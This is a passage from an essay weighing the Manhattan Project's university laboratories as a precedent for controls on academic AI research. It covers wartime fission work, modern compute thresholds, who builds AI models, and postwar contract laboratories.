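# The Manhattan Project's University Laboratories as a Precedent for Controls on Academic AI Research

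## The wartime laboratories at Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia and Princeton

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with help from Britain and Canada. Most of its money went into factories and new towns in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico. The science came largely from university departments, and Columbia, Princeton, Chicago and the University of California at Berkeley did a great deal of it. Between 1939 and 1946, the scientists there and the officials who funded them tried a series of ways to keep dangerous results from an enemy without stopping the work.

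Universities that do AI research now face a related choice about whether their laboratories should submit to dual-use review, publication restraint or security clearance when they do capability work. Does the wartime case give any reason to think that these controls would help? Capability work is research meant to let AI systems do more, or do the same at lower cost. It includes developing a training method that halves the computing bill, but not surveying how students use chatbots.

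Dual-use research has results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In dual-use review, someone other than the researcher examines a project for possible misuse, before or during the work. Publication restraint usually comes later, when researchers delay, limit or withhold their results, by choice or because a rule requires it. A government investigates a person's background before deciding whether to grant a security clearance, which allows access to classified information. Classified information is information the government has formally designated secret, with penalties for disclosure.

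Academic physicists, who until then had published freely, came under some form of each control during the war. The four campuses did different work, at different times and for different funders, so how much their experience can teach depends on the details. Columbia in early 1939 had a few physicists and a graduate student working with hardly any money, while in 1944 guards at Berkeley checked the passes of nearly 1,200 staff.

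### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

An atom's nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and uranium has 92. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which has 143 neutrons and the same chemistry.

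In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons turned some of their uranium into barium, a far lighter element. Lise Meitner, a former colleague who had fled the Nazis to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two. Frisch named the process fission. The pieces weigh a little less than the nucleus they came from, and the lost mass turns into energy. Fission also releases neutrons, usually two, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy. If those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a chain reaction.

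A chain reaction depends on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. At 1 it runs steadily, and above 1 each generation of fissions is *k* times as large as the last. With *k* at 2, a single fission leads to about 10²⁴ fissions in the eightieth generation, enough to use up nearly half a kilogram of uranium. Neutrons escape through the surface, so a lump below a certain size, the critical mass, cannot sustain the reaction.

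Getting *k* up to 1 is difficult in natural uranium because uranium-238 absorbs neutrons of certain intermediate speeds without splitting. Slow neutrons mostly avoid this absorption and readily split uranium-235, so experimenters mix the uranium with a moderator, a light material such as graphite whose atoms slow neutrons while absorbing few of them. The wartime scientists called such an assembly a pile, but it is now called a reactor.

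A slow-neutron reaction can produce power, but it makes a poor bomb, since the metal would blow itself apart before much of it had split. A bomb needs a compact mass in which fast neutrons sustain the chain reaction. Natural uranium cannot sustain such a reaction, but nearly pure uranium-235 and plutonium, element 94, can. Uranium-235 has to be separated from natural uranium by physical means, because it behaves chemically like uranium-238, and the two isotopes differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent. Plutonium is made from uranium-238, which absorbs a neutron to become uranium-239. This decays with a half-life of 23 minutes into neptunium, which decays with a half-life of 2.3 days into plutonium-239. A pile running on natural uranium therefore produces plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. The project pursued isotope separation and plutonium production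 side by side to the end of the war.

### Columbia

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr landed in New York on 16 January 1939 with the news of fission. Within weeks two groups at Columbia were measuring how many neutrons it released. Enrico Fermi, an Italian who had just won the Nobel Prize, worked with the graduate student Herbert Anderson, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, worked with Walter Zinn. *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, a chronology from the American Institute of Physics' Physics History Network, reports that by March both groups, and another in Paris, had found enough neutrons per fission to make a chain reaction conceivable. In April the Columbia physicists tried water as a moderator and found that its hydrogen absorbed too many neutrons. Szilard hoped that graphite would work instead.

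In early 1940 their colleague John Dunning used tiny samples that Alfred Nier had separated at the University of Minnesota to show that slow neutrons split uranium-235 and not the common isotope. Bohr had proposed this a year before, while Fermi had guessed the opposite.

This work cost very little. The first government money for uranium research was $6,000 for materials, in February 1940. By November 1940, when Columbia received a contract for $40,000, only about $3,200 had been spent, on graphite and cadmium. These figures come from Atomic Archive's text of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history that the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth wrote for the War Department in 1945. In September 1941 Fermi's team measured a pile eight feet square and eleven feet high. The result was disappointing, though better materials and a better design promised improvement. Fermi and the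 pile work moved to Chicago a few months later.

Research on isotope separation stayed at Columbia. Dunning and the chemist Harold Urey, another Nobel laureate, concentrated on gaseous diffusion, in which a pump forces uranium hexafluoride gas through a porous barrier. Lighter molecules move slightly faster and so pass through slightly more often. The two kinds of molecule weigh 349 and 352 units, so even a perfect barrier can enrich the gas by a factor of only √(352/349), or about 1.004, at each pass. Reaching 90 per cent uranium-235 takes more than 1,600 passes. The barrier needed millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch and had to withstand a corrosive gas. Dunning's team tested candidate materials in pieces no larger than a coin. The Physics History Network credits the team with a measurable separation in December 1941, but by Gosling's account it had still produced no uranium-235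 when the project's leaders compared methods in November 1942 and decided to continue with diffusion.

The work that followed at Columbia was closer to industry than to a physics department. The Department of Energy's *Columbia University* recounts that the researchers ran a twelve-stage pilot plant in the physics building in autumn 1942, and that the university accepted a War Department contract on 1 May 1943. The work then took the cover name SAM Laboratories, with Urey as director, and moved to a building a few blocks north of the campus. Almost 1,000 people worked there by 1944. The chemical company Carbide and Carbon took over the management in February 1945.

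### Princeton

Princeton's largest contribution was theoretical. Bohr spent early 1939 there and wrote "The Mechanism of Nuclear Fission" with John Wheeler. The paper treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid that wobbles and divides. The *Physical Review* published it in September 1939, the month the war began.

Louis Turner had just reviewed the whole literature on fission. In May 1940 he suggested to Szilard that uranium-238, though useless as an explosive itself, would turn into heavier elements when it absorbed neutrons, and that one of these, element 94, would probably split as easily as uranium-235. He did not know that experimenters at Berkeley were already partway to producing element 94. Fermi's pile had looked like a source of power, but Turner's idea made it look like a way to make bomb material. Turner withheld a paper on the subject, one of several that physicists held back at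 the time.

Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian theorist, did more practical work than most of his colleagues. In 1939 he had helped Szilard bring the possibility of an atomic bomb to the attention of Albert Einstein and, through him, President Roosevelt. From early 1942 he led the theoretical work on chain reactions, first at Princeton and then at Chicago, where his group designed reactors to produce plutonium. The plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, followed a design in one of his reports.

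Smyth, who chaired the physics department, ran the campus experiments. From February 1941 Robert Wilson, Edward Creutz and others collected data for the chain-reaction work. That December Smyth and Wilson began to develop the isotron, an electromagnetic separator that Wilson had invented. It worked on a small scale, but the project dropped it in early 1943 in favour of Berkeley's machine. One member of the group said this left "a research team without a problem". Most of the team moved to Los Alamos, the new bomb laboratory in New Mexico, with three carloads of apparatus. Their Princeton landlords were given no explanation, and the physicists' letters continued to arrive with Princeton postmarks after they had left.

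That last detail comes from the Princeton Alumni Weekly of 28 September 1945, which also reported that three-quarters of the physics staff of 1941 had worked on the bomb and the rest on other war research. An alumni magazine has reason to exaggerate its university's role, but a head count leaves little room for that, and this one gives a fair idea of how fully war work occupied a department of this kind.

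### Berkeley

Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory was already the largest enterprise in American nuclear physics. Lawrence had invented the cyclotron, a machine that uses a magnet to keep charged particles circling as they gain energy, and he raised money for ever bigger ones. In 1940 Edwin McMillan and a visitor, Philip Abelson, identified neptunium in uranium that they had bombarded at the 60-inch cyclotron. McMillan left for radar work before he could identify the next element, plutonium. Glenn Seaborg, Emilio Segrè and two collaborators did so in early 1941, and in May they reported that slow neutrons were 1.7 times as likely to split it as to split uranium-235, which confirmed Turner's prediction. When Seaborg moved to Chicago in April 1942, he carried the world's supply of plutonium on the train in his briefcase.

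Lawrence himself backed electromagnetic separation. A magnetic field bends a beam of charged atoms into a curve, and for atoms of equal energy the radius grows with the square root of the mass. If the uranium-235 beam has a radius of one metre, uranium-235 and uranium-238 land about 13 millimetres apart after half a circle, so separate pockets can collect them. The principle was sound, but by Gosling's figure a single instrument of the 1940 type would have needed 27,000 years to produce one gram of uranium-235.

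Few people besides Lawrence thought the method could work on an industrial scale. He converted his 37-inch cyclotron into a device he named the calutron, after California, obtained $400,000 from Washington in December 1941, and by March 1942 had enriched a sample fivefold. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Deflecting Physics for War* describes how ovals of 96 calutrons went up at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, without a full pilot plant and at first broke down, while Berkeley staff rushed back and forth to repair them. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb passed through these machines. The Berkeley laboratory grew from a prewar staff small enough to pose for a photograph inside the frame of one magnet to 826 staff and 65 guards in May 1943.

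Berkeley's third piece of work needed almost no equipment. In the summer of 1942 the theorist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group to work out how a bomb would behave. *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel, 1992) lists eight participants besides Oppenheimer, among them Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Robert Serber. They concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much material as had been estimated six months earlier. They also discussed a far more powerful weapon that would use fission to ignite the fusion of heavy hydrogen. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) explains that their report helped the project's leaders decide how to produce the material and whether to proceed with the bomb. These nine people did some of the most weapon-specific research on any of the four campuses, and a control based on large machines or large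 budgets would have missed them.

### Chicago

In January 1942 Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, decided to bring the scattered chain-reaction research to his campus. He gave the new laboratory a cover name, the Metallurgical Laboratory. Its first tasks were to achieve a chain reaction in natural uranium, to show that chemists could separate the plutonium it produced, and to gather the data for an explosive reaction. Fermi led the experiments on the pile, Wigner led the theoretical work, and Frank Spedding led the chemistry at first.

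The chemists had to plan a plutonium industry before the physicists had achieved a chain reaction and before Seaborg's team isolated the first visible quantity of plutonium in August 1942. The physicists were still waiting for purer materials. The Chicago chapter of Smyth's history, available at Atomic Archive, tracks the progress through values of *k*, calculated for a pile of infinite size. The value was about 0.87 with the commercial uranium oxide of 1941, 0.98 with a purer grade that began to arrive in May 1942, and 1.007 in July with oxide that a St. Louis chemical firm had purified with ether.

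Fermi's team built the full pile in a racket court under the stands of Stagg Field, the university's football ground. Compton had chosen the site, in the middle of a large city, without telling his superiors. The pile contained 400 tons of graphite and some 56 tons of uranium, nearly all of it as oxide because pure metal was still scarce. On 2 December 1942 it sustained the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. Operators could control the reaction because about 1 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, by anything from a hundredth of a second to a minute. If *k* stays very close to 1, this delay makes the reaction grow slowly enough for operators to respond with strips of neutron-absorbing material.

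About 2,000 people worked at the laboratory at its peak in mid-1944. The Department of Energy's *Life at the Met Lab* describes their daily life as not very different from life at their home universities, except that they could not discuss their work with colleagues across the campus or with their families. By then the project's main work had moved to the DuPont company, which was building the production reactors, and to Los Alamos. By March 1945 every division except health had lost at least a fifth of its employees. On 1 July 1946 the laboratory became Argonne National Laboratory, the first American national laboratory.

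### Sponsors and dates

Universities and private foundations paid for most fission research in 1939 and 1940. Roosevelt's Advisory Committee on Uranium, under Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, first met in October 1939 and mostly waited for results. In June 1940 Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body under the engineer and administrator Vannevar Bush. It absorbed the Uranium Committee and began to sign contracts with universities. A year later Bush became director of a new and stronger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and the National Defense Research Committee continued within it.

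Spending on uranium research stayed small until the end of 1941. That November the sixteen approved projects totalled about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone had a budget of several million. The effort then expanded because a British committee, code-named MAUD, had reported in July that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that an existing aircraft could carry, and because the United States entered the war in December. Bush put three leading university scientists, Urey at Columbia, Lawrence at Berkeley and Compton at Chicago, in charge of the main national research programmes.

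The Army joined the project in 1942 because the next step was construction. The proposed 1943 budget included about $54 million for the Army's share of the work and about $30 million for university research and pilot plants under Bush's office. General Leslie Groves took command in September 1942, and the Army took over the research contracts too in the first half of 1943.

By then, academics on small budgets had found most of the essential physics. They had measured the neutrons released by fission, identified uranium-235 as the isotope they needed, and discovered plutonium. They had not separated a useful quantity of uranium-235 or started a chain reaction, which required materials and factories that only a government at war was likely to buy.

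| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1939 | Bohr brings the news of fission to the United States |
| October 1939 | The Uranium Committee holds its first meeting |
| March 1940 | Dunning and Nier show that slow neutrons split uranium-235 |
| June 1940 | Roosevelt creates the National Defense Research Committee |
| Early 1941 | Seaborg's group at Berkeley identifies plutonium |
| June 1941 | Roosevelt creates the Office of Scientific Research and Development |
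| January 1942 | Compton concentrates the pile research at Chicago |
| Summer 1942 | Oppenheimer's group studies bomb design at Berkeley |
| August 1942 | The Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gives the project its name |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's pile at Chicago sustains a chain reaction |
| March 1943 | Oppenheimer and his first staff arrive in New Mexico |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists test a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert |
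| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft drop a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki |
| 1 August 1946 | President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a civilian commission to run the programme and makes nuclear information secret by law |

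## What university AI laboratories do now, and how their position differs from 1942

University scientists led the research on the bomb in 1942. Universities have no comparable role in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, nearly all of which companies build. Controls on university laboratories would mostly affect smaller projects that companies later take up, and the researchers who work on them.

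### Who builds the leading models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, counts 95 notable AI models for 2025, using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, and companies and universities together produced five. Other organisations produced the remaining two. OpenAI released 19. Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities of the past decade, have each produced 26 notable models since 2014, compared with Google's 191.

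These figures show who builds finished systems. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), Epoch lists a model if it improved on the state of the art, was widely cited, had over a million monthly users, was historically important or cost over a million dollars to train. Few universities can meet the thresholds for users or cost. Epoch also counts a model as joint work only when companies and universities each supply at least 30 per cent of its authors, so a company model with two or three academic co-authors may count as industry alone.

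Universities still produce most AI publications. In 2024 they accounted for 68 per cent, by Stanford HAI's count, and companies for 11 per cent. Companies produced 19 of the hundred most-cited papers in 2022 but six in 2024. One likely reason is that they now publish less about their best work. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

Most of the academic work is small in scale. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models, submitted to eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Senior authors at 611 academic institutions accounted for 4,851 of the papers, and senior authors at 163 companies for 1,425. The median accepted paper had five authors and used four GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. Only about one paper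 in six stated the number of GPUs, but a survey of 229 authors gave similar results. Thirteen per cent of the papers dealt with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The rest mostly adapted trained models or studied how to run them, most often using Meta's openly released Llama series.

Kothari, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Building the AI-Forward Research University*, written for the Boston Consulting Group, estimate that about ten universities worldwide could compete with the leading companies in developing such models. They do not explain how they reached that number, which is hard to reconcile with a year in which universities produced only one notable model on their own.

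### What universities still supply

The clearest contribution is in algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 methods that went into the pretraining of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He classed seven of them as academic, including these five:

- **Byte-pair encoding** (Edinburgh, 2015) settles what units of text a model reads. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so that common words become one unit and rare words stay in pieces.
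- **AdamW** (Freiburg, 2017) is a rule for adjusting the model weights, the numbers learned in training. At each step it corrects the weights for the model's errors and, as a separate operation, shrinks them all slightly, which helps the model cope with data it has not seen.
- **RMSNorm** (Edinburgh, 2019) keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range by dividing them by their root mean square. The earlier method also subtracted their average, and leaving that step out saves time.
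- **FlashAttention** (Stanford, 2022) speeds up the step in which a language model compares each unit of text with the others. A text of *n* units needs a table of about *n*² comparisons, and older programs wrote the whole table to the chip's main memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through it in blocks that fit in a small, fast memory, and arrives at the same answer.
- **Ring attention** (Berkeley, 2023) divides a long text among many chips and passes intermediate results around them in a ring, so the model can handle texts too long for any one chip.

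Seven out of 36 is less than a fifth, and the transformer, the basic design of both models, came from Google. The true share could be higher or lower, because Barnett left out the later stages of training and could not examine closed models. He also notes that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work.

Sorting methods by sector also hides how closely universities and companies work together. Tri Dao's group at Princeton developed the latest version of FlashAttention with collaborators at Meta, Nvidia and Colfax Research (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, *FlashAttention-4*, 2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply matrices more than twice as fast as the previous generation, but their shared memory and their circuits for calculating exponentials are no faster, so older code leaves the multiplying circuits idle, as the technical blogger minseoc03 explains in *FlashAttention-4*.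 The new version is designed around this imbalance. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI, have since built one of their own tools on it (PyTorch, *FlexAttention FlashAttention-4*). A rule that applied only on campus would cover only some of the researchers who developed FlashAttention-4.

Universities also supply data and tests. Meta ended Llama 3's training with a phase on especially good data, a practice that Barnett traces to an academic project for comparing training datasets. Stanford's HELM tests score many models on the same tasks. Universities hold long-running health studies, genetic databases and decades of agricultural field trials, which companies cannot easily reproduce. The open models that universities release tend to be small or adapted from a company's model. Kothari and colleagues cite research that found company models were on average 29 times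 as large as academic ones.

The balance between universities and companies is more even in scientific AI. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, came from Nvidia and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory that partners with Stanford, Berkeley and the University of California, San Francisco. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer. Such models are specialised, so a control written only for frontier AI would not cover them, regardless of their potential for misuse.

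Roughly 70 per cent of people who complete AI-related doctorates in the United States take jobs in industry, up from 20 per cent two decades ago, Kothari and colleagues report. A large technology company may pay an AI researcher between $500,000 and $2 million a year, while an assistant professor's base salary is $120,000 to $150,000. The 70 per cent figure is not new, since *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) takes the same number from earlier work, and more recent data may show a reversal. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the Stanford index, reports that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates went into academia. Even if that reversal lasts, a control on what doctoral students may learn or publish would affect many of the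 companies' future staff.

### How much computing a campus has

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. State laws on frontier AI, such as California's, apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Take a university laboratory with 300 modern chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of that speed, and that the laboratory gives all of them to one training run for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

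300 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10²³ operations

That is about one hundredth of the threshold. At the same rate the laboratory would need some 26 years to reach it.

Horizon, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) of the University of Texas at Austin, is far more powerful. TACC (2024) describes it as the largest academic supercomputer for open research that the National Science Foundation funds. Its graphics processors were running by July 2026, and it opened to early users on 17 November. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) lists 4,000 Blackwell chips with a combined speed of 20 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. At the same 40 per cent of full speed for the same 90 days, Horizon would perform 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, over half the threshold.

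The published speed is probably too high, though. It implies 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, while minseoc03 gives Blackwell's peak as 2.25 × 10¹⁵. Manufacturers often quote the speed for the special case in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, which doubles the figure. At the lower speed, a 90-day run would perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and Horizon would cross the threshold after about 320 days.

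No single AI group is likely to get the machine for that long, because it will also run simulations of galaxies, earthquakes, viruses and the forces inside atomic nuclei, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). Horizon is also small compared with what companies own. By Stanford HAI's figure, the world had AI chips equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100s. Horizon's chips are equivalent to about 9,000, or one in every 1,900. Its foundation grant is $457 million over ten years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, so on average each spent as much as that grant in less than two days.

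A threshold of 10²⁶ operations therefore does not cover almost any university laboratory, even without a legal exemption. It also does not cover the development of algorithms, because that takes very little computing. The next table gives Barnett's estimates of the operations used for the experiments in six academic papers, with the time the 300-chip laboratory would need to repeat them.

| Result | Operations | Time on 300 chips |
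|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 75 seconds |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2 minutes |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 19 minutes |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| Ring attention | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Final training on high-quality data | 1.25 × 10²³ | 12 days |

The time for ring attention is hypothetical, because the Berkeley group's hardware was faster than all 300 chips combined. The estimates also leave out failed experiments, which papers seldom report. Even if FlashAttention actually required a hundred times the published figure, the total was less than a thousandth of the threshold.

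Once such a method is public, anyone with more chips can apply it to a larger run. Suppose a university group finds a way to halve the operations needed for a given level of ability. A company that uses 10²⁶ operations can then train a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁶. Another developer, whose planned model needed 1.5 × 10²⁶, can build it with 7.5 × 10²⁵ and fall outside the law. Better algorithms can cut the operations needed by more than half.

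*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares two models of similar ability. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure, but few doubt that its methods saved a lot of chip time.

The best defence of a compute threshold is that a method becomes dangerous only when somebody uses it to train a very large model, which the threshold covers. This holds for companies within the law's reach, and only while dangerous abilities require large training runs. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, then after a little over four years the 300-chip laboratory could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation model.

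Tighter limits would not help much. Barnett calculates that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 methods if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. But new methods need more and more hardware, and if his trend continues, the median one will require the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Most university groups have less than that, so their share of such results may shrink even without controls.

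### The comparison with 1942

A university AI group today has more in common with Columbia in 1939 and 1940 than with any of the four campuses in 1942, because its cheap results matter most once a much richer organisation builds on them. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, attributes around 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost to the uranium and plutonium sites and 4 per cent to Los Alamos. In AI, too, ideas cost much less to develop than the facilities needed to exploit them.

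The difference from 1942 is that companies now own the data centres and lead the research. In 1942 the government was the only customer for a bomb, and it could bring the scientists, factories and secrets under one authority. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that generative AI had its intellectual foundations in universities, but that its breakthroughs increasingly rely on data and computing that universities cannot get on comparable terms. The government pays for some AI research on campus, but it does not direct the field, and controls on universities would not reach the most advanced work.

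Controls would also have to cover far more groups than the sixteen uranium projects of late 1941. The conference papers that Hao and colleagues collected came from 774 universities and companies, many of which have several independent groups. Much of the work is done outside the United States. Of the hundred most-cited AI papers of 2024, 41 had authors in China and 46 had authors in the United States.

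The purpose of a result was also easier to identify in 1942. The physicists who met at Berkeley that summer were studying how to make a bomb explode, and a reviewer could have recognised that from the title of the meeting. FlashAttention works equally well in a translation program, a model of proteins and a system for writing malicious software, so neither the researcher nor a reviewer can point to a harmful application that is separate from the useful ones.

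Bomb-makers also depended on enriched uranium or plutonium. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, nearly all of which come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. That makes chips a plausible point of control for the largest models. But chips are ordinary commercial goods, universities already own thousands of them, and a group developing an algorithm may need only a handful.

AI research is also easier to copy than the Manhattan Project's work was. A method can be set out in a paper and some code, and a trained model is a file. Anyone who obtains the weights can run and modify the model without repeating the training. Plutonium could not be copied, and a physicist who knew the whole design of the Chicago pile still needed hundreds of tons of pure graphite to build another.

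The wartime scientists mostly accepted controls, including secrecy, because of a widely shared fear that Germany would build the bomb first. They overestimated Germany's progress. Wellerstein notes that Germany explored the idea but never committed the resources for a real production programme. AI researchers have no comparable shared fear. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, believe that the present course has a high likelihood of ending in catastrophe, and they want governments to build the means to halt frontier development. Many other researchers think that estimate is far too high. Alarm about AI also does not necessarily lead to support for a new Manhattan Project, since Barnett and Scher consider a national race to build advanced AI unacceptably dangerous.

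AI systems now write code and run experiments for the people who develop AI. This has no wartime counterpart, since the pile at Stagg Field could not help Fermi design the next one. The practice has reached academic computing, and TACC tells Horizon's users that they are responsible for any process an AI system launches on their behalf. A small group with capable AI agents can do work that once took a large one, so the number of staff is a weaker guide to what a laboratory can produce. Controls on personnel also become harder to define when software that the laboratory rents from a company does some of the work.

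### Whether the analogy can still instruct

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, ran keyword searches in academic databases and on the web, then followed up the reference lists of what she found. She included works in English that were mainly about AI risk or governance, explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, engaged with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations.

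She sorted the works by the problem they addressed. Some cover the early years of nuclear technology, including Szilard's attempts at secrecy, and reach different conclusions about whether secrecy helped. Others cover strategy between rival states and borrow ideas such as deterrence. A large group considers international institutions, above all an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Most of these authors stress that the model fits software poorly. The most optimistic works concern domestic safety rules and draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations. She has no separate category for university laboratories, and only the works on the early years come close to the subject.

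The papers Hatz reviews justify comparing AI with nuclear technology on the grounds that both could cause harm on a large scale, have civilian and military uses, and came from scientific breakthroughs. They also acknowledge most of the differences described above. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, for three reasons. Nuclear history supplies concepts for describing competition between states. It also provides warnings, including cases where the comparison shows that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. And it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international authority.

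The critics she answers have a strong case against copying nuclear policy. Kaushik, and Klyman and Piliero, object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Stewart points out that software is hard to detect, and Boudreaux and colleagues point out that governments disagree about the risks. Wellerstein, writing before the current debate about AI, objects to the habit of calling for a new Manhattan Project whenever somebody wants a large research budget. The real project was secret, cost five times its original estimate and had almost no outside scrutiny, and in his view only a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb could justify another. He complains that people forget the secrecy, which is a reason to study the project's controls more closely.

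Hatz's reply answers the claim that differences make the comparison worthless, but her sample cannot show how often it is worthless, because she selected works that drew recommendations from it. Counting failures as lessons is also a problem. If a nuclear policy that would transfer is a model and one that would not is a warning, any episode in history can yield advice. Two of the works in her review acknowledge a related weakness, which is that there is only one nuclear history and nobody can rerun it with a different policy.

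Whether a wartime control is a useful precedent depends on why it worked or failed, and whether the same cause is present in AI. Guarding the uranium plants restricted bomb-making because nobody could make a bomb without the material inside them. FlashAttention's users need only its code, so guarding a university computer room would not restrict its use in the same way. Withholding a paper is a closer comparison because the papers withheld in 1940, like AI papers now, contained ideas that a small group had found and that others might find for themselves.

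## Government contracts and the move of secret work off campus

Until 1940 the American government mostly developed weapons in its own arsenals or bought them from companies. That year the National Defense Research Committee began to place large weapons projects with universities. Killian (1982) calls this decision revolutionary in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*. He had been president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which ran one of the largest of these projects. By his count, the Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 800 contracts with nonprofit institutions, most of them universities, and spent over $330 million on these contracts.

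A typical contract specified a research problem, set a deadline for a report and reimbursed the university's costs, including a share of its overheads, without a profit. The researchers stayed on a university payroll, but officials in Washington chose the problems and required secrecy. The government controlled the research by paying for it, so the contracts did not bind anyone who turned the money down. This limit mattered little in wartime, when most nuclear physicists wanted to take part.

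### The Los Alamos contract

The Army first planned to put the scientists at Los Alamos in uniform. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists at MIT's radar laboratory whose help Oppenheimer wanted, objected that a military laboratory would not leave scientists free enough to do good work. As a compromise, the University of California agreed to run a civilian laboratory under a contract that took effect on 1 January 1943. The Army meant to take over when the dangerous work of assembling a bomb began, but it never did.

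The government supplied the money, land, buildings and guards, while the university handled payroll and purchasing and lent its name. The university's buyers worked from an office in Los Angeles so that suppliers would not learn where the equipment was going. The university was the scientists' legal employer, but Oppenheimer recruited them and answered to General Groves for their work.

University officers had almost no part in the research. Robert Underhill negotiated the contract for the regents, the university's governing board, without knowing that the laboratory was to design a bomb. He could check that Los Alamos paid its bills, but he could not judge whether the work was dangerous or whether a university should be doing it.

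Killian considers the wartime arrangement a success for both science and security. He quotes James Baxter's history of the wartime research office, which concluded that carefully instructed civilians could keep secrets as well as soldiers could. Baxter published in 1946, before the public learned that Soviet agents had worked at Los Alamos.

### Contract laboratories after the war

Killian recalls that after the war scientists hurried back to places where they and their students could work in the open, and that practically all universities banned secret research from their campuses. The government still wanted the research, so universities ran contract laboratories for government sponsors, often away from campus. The University of Chicago ran Argonne. The University of California kept Los Alamos and later added a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. Johns Hopkins kept its Applied Physics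 Laboratory, and MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory to work on air defence.

According to Rohde's *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (2026), the government preferred not to hire these scientists directly because many researchers feared for their independence in government service, and a job at a university laboratory carried more prestige. Universities gained money, expensive equipment and access to classified knowledge.

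Rohde, a historian at the University of Michigan, argues that the independence was partly for show. A laboratory that depended on one agency's contracts had to give that agency what it wanted, including secrecy. She quotes Henry Smyth of Princeton, who served after the war on the Atomic Energy Commission, the Manhattan Project's civilian successor. In Smyth's words, such laboratories offered "secrecy, and big groups of scientists who will take orders". A professor could turn down a military project and still have a job teaching and publishing, but the staff of a contract laboratory usually had no such alternative.

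### Willow Run

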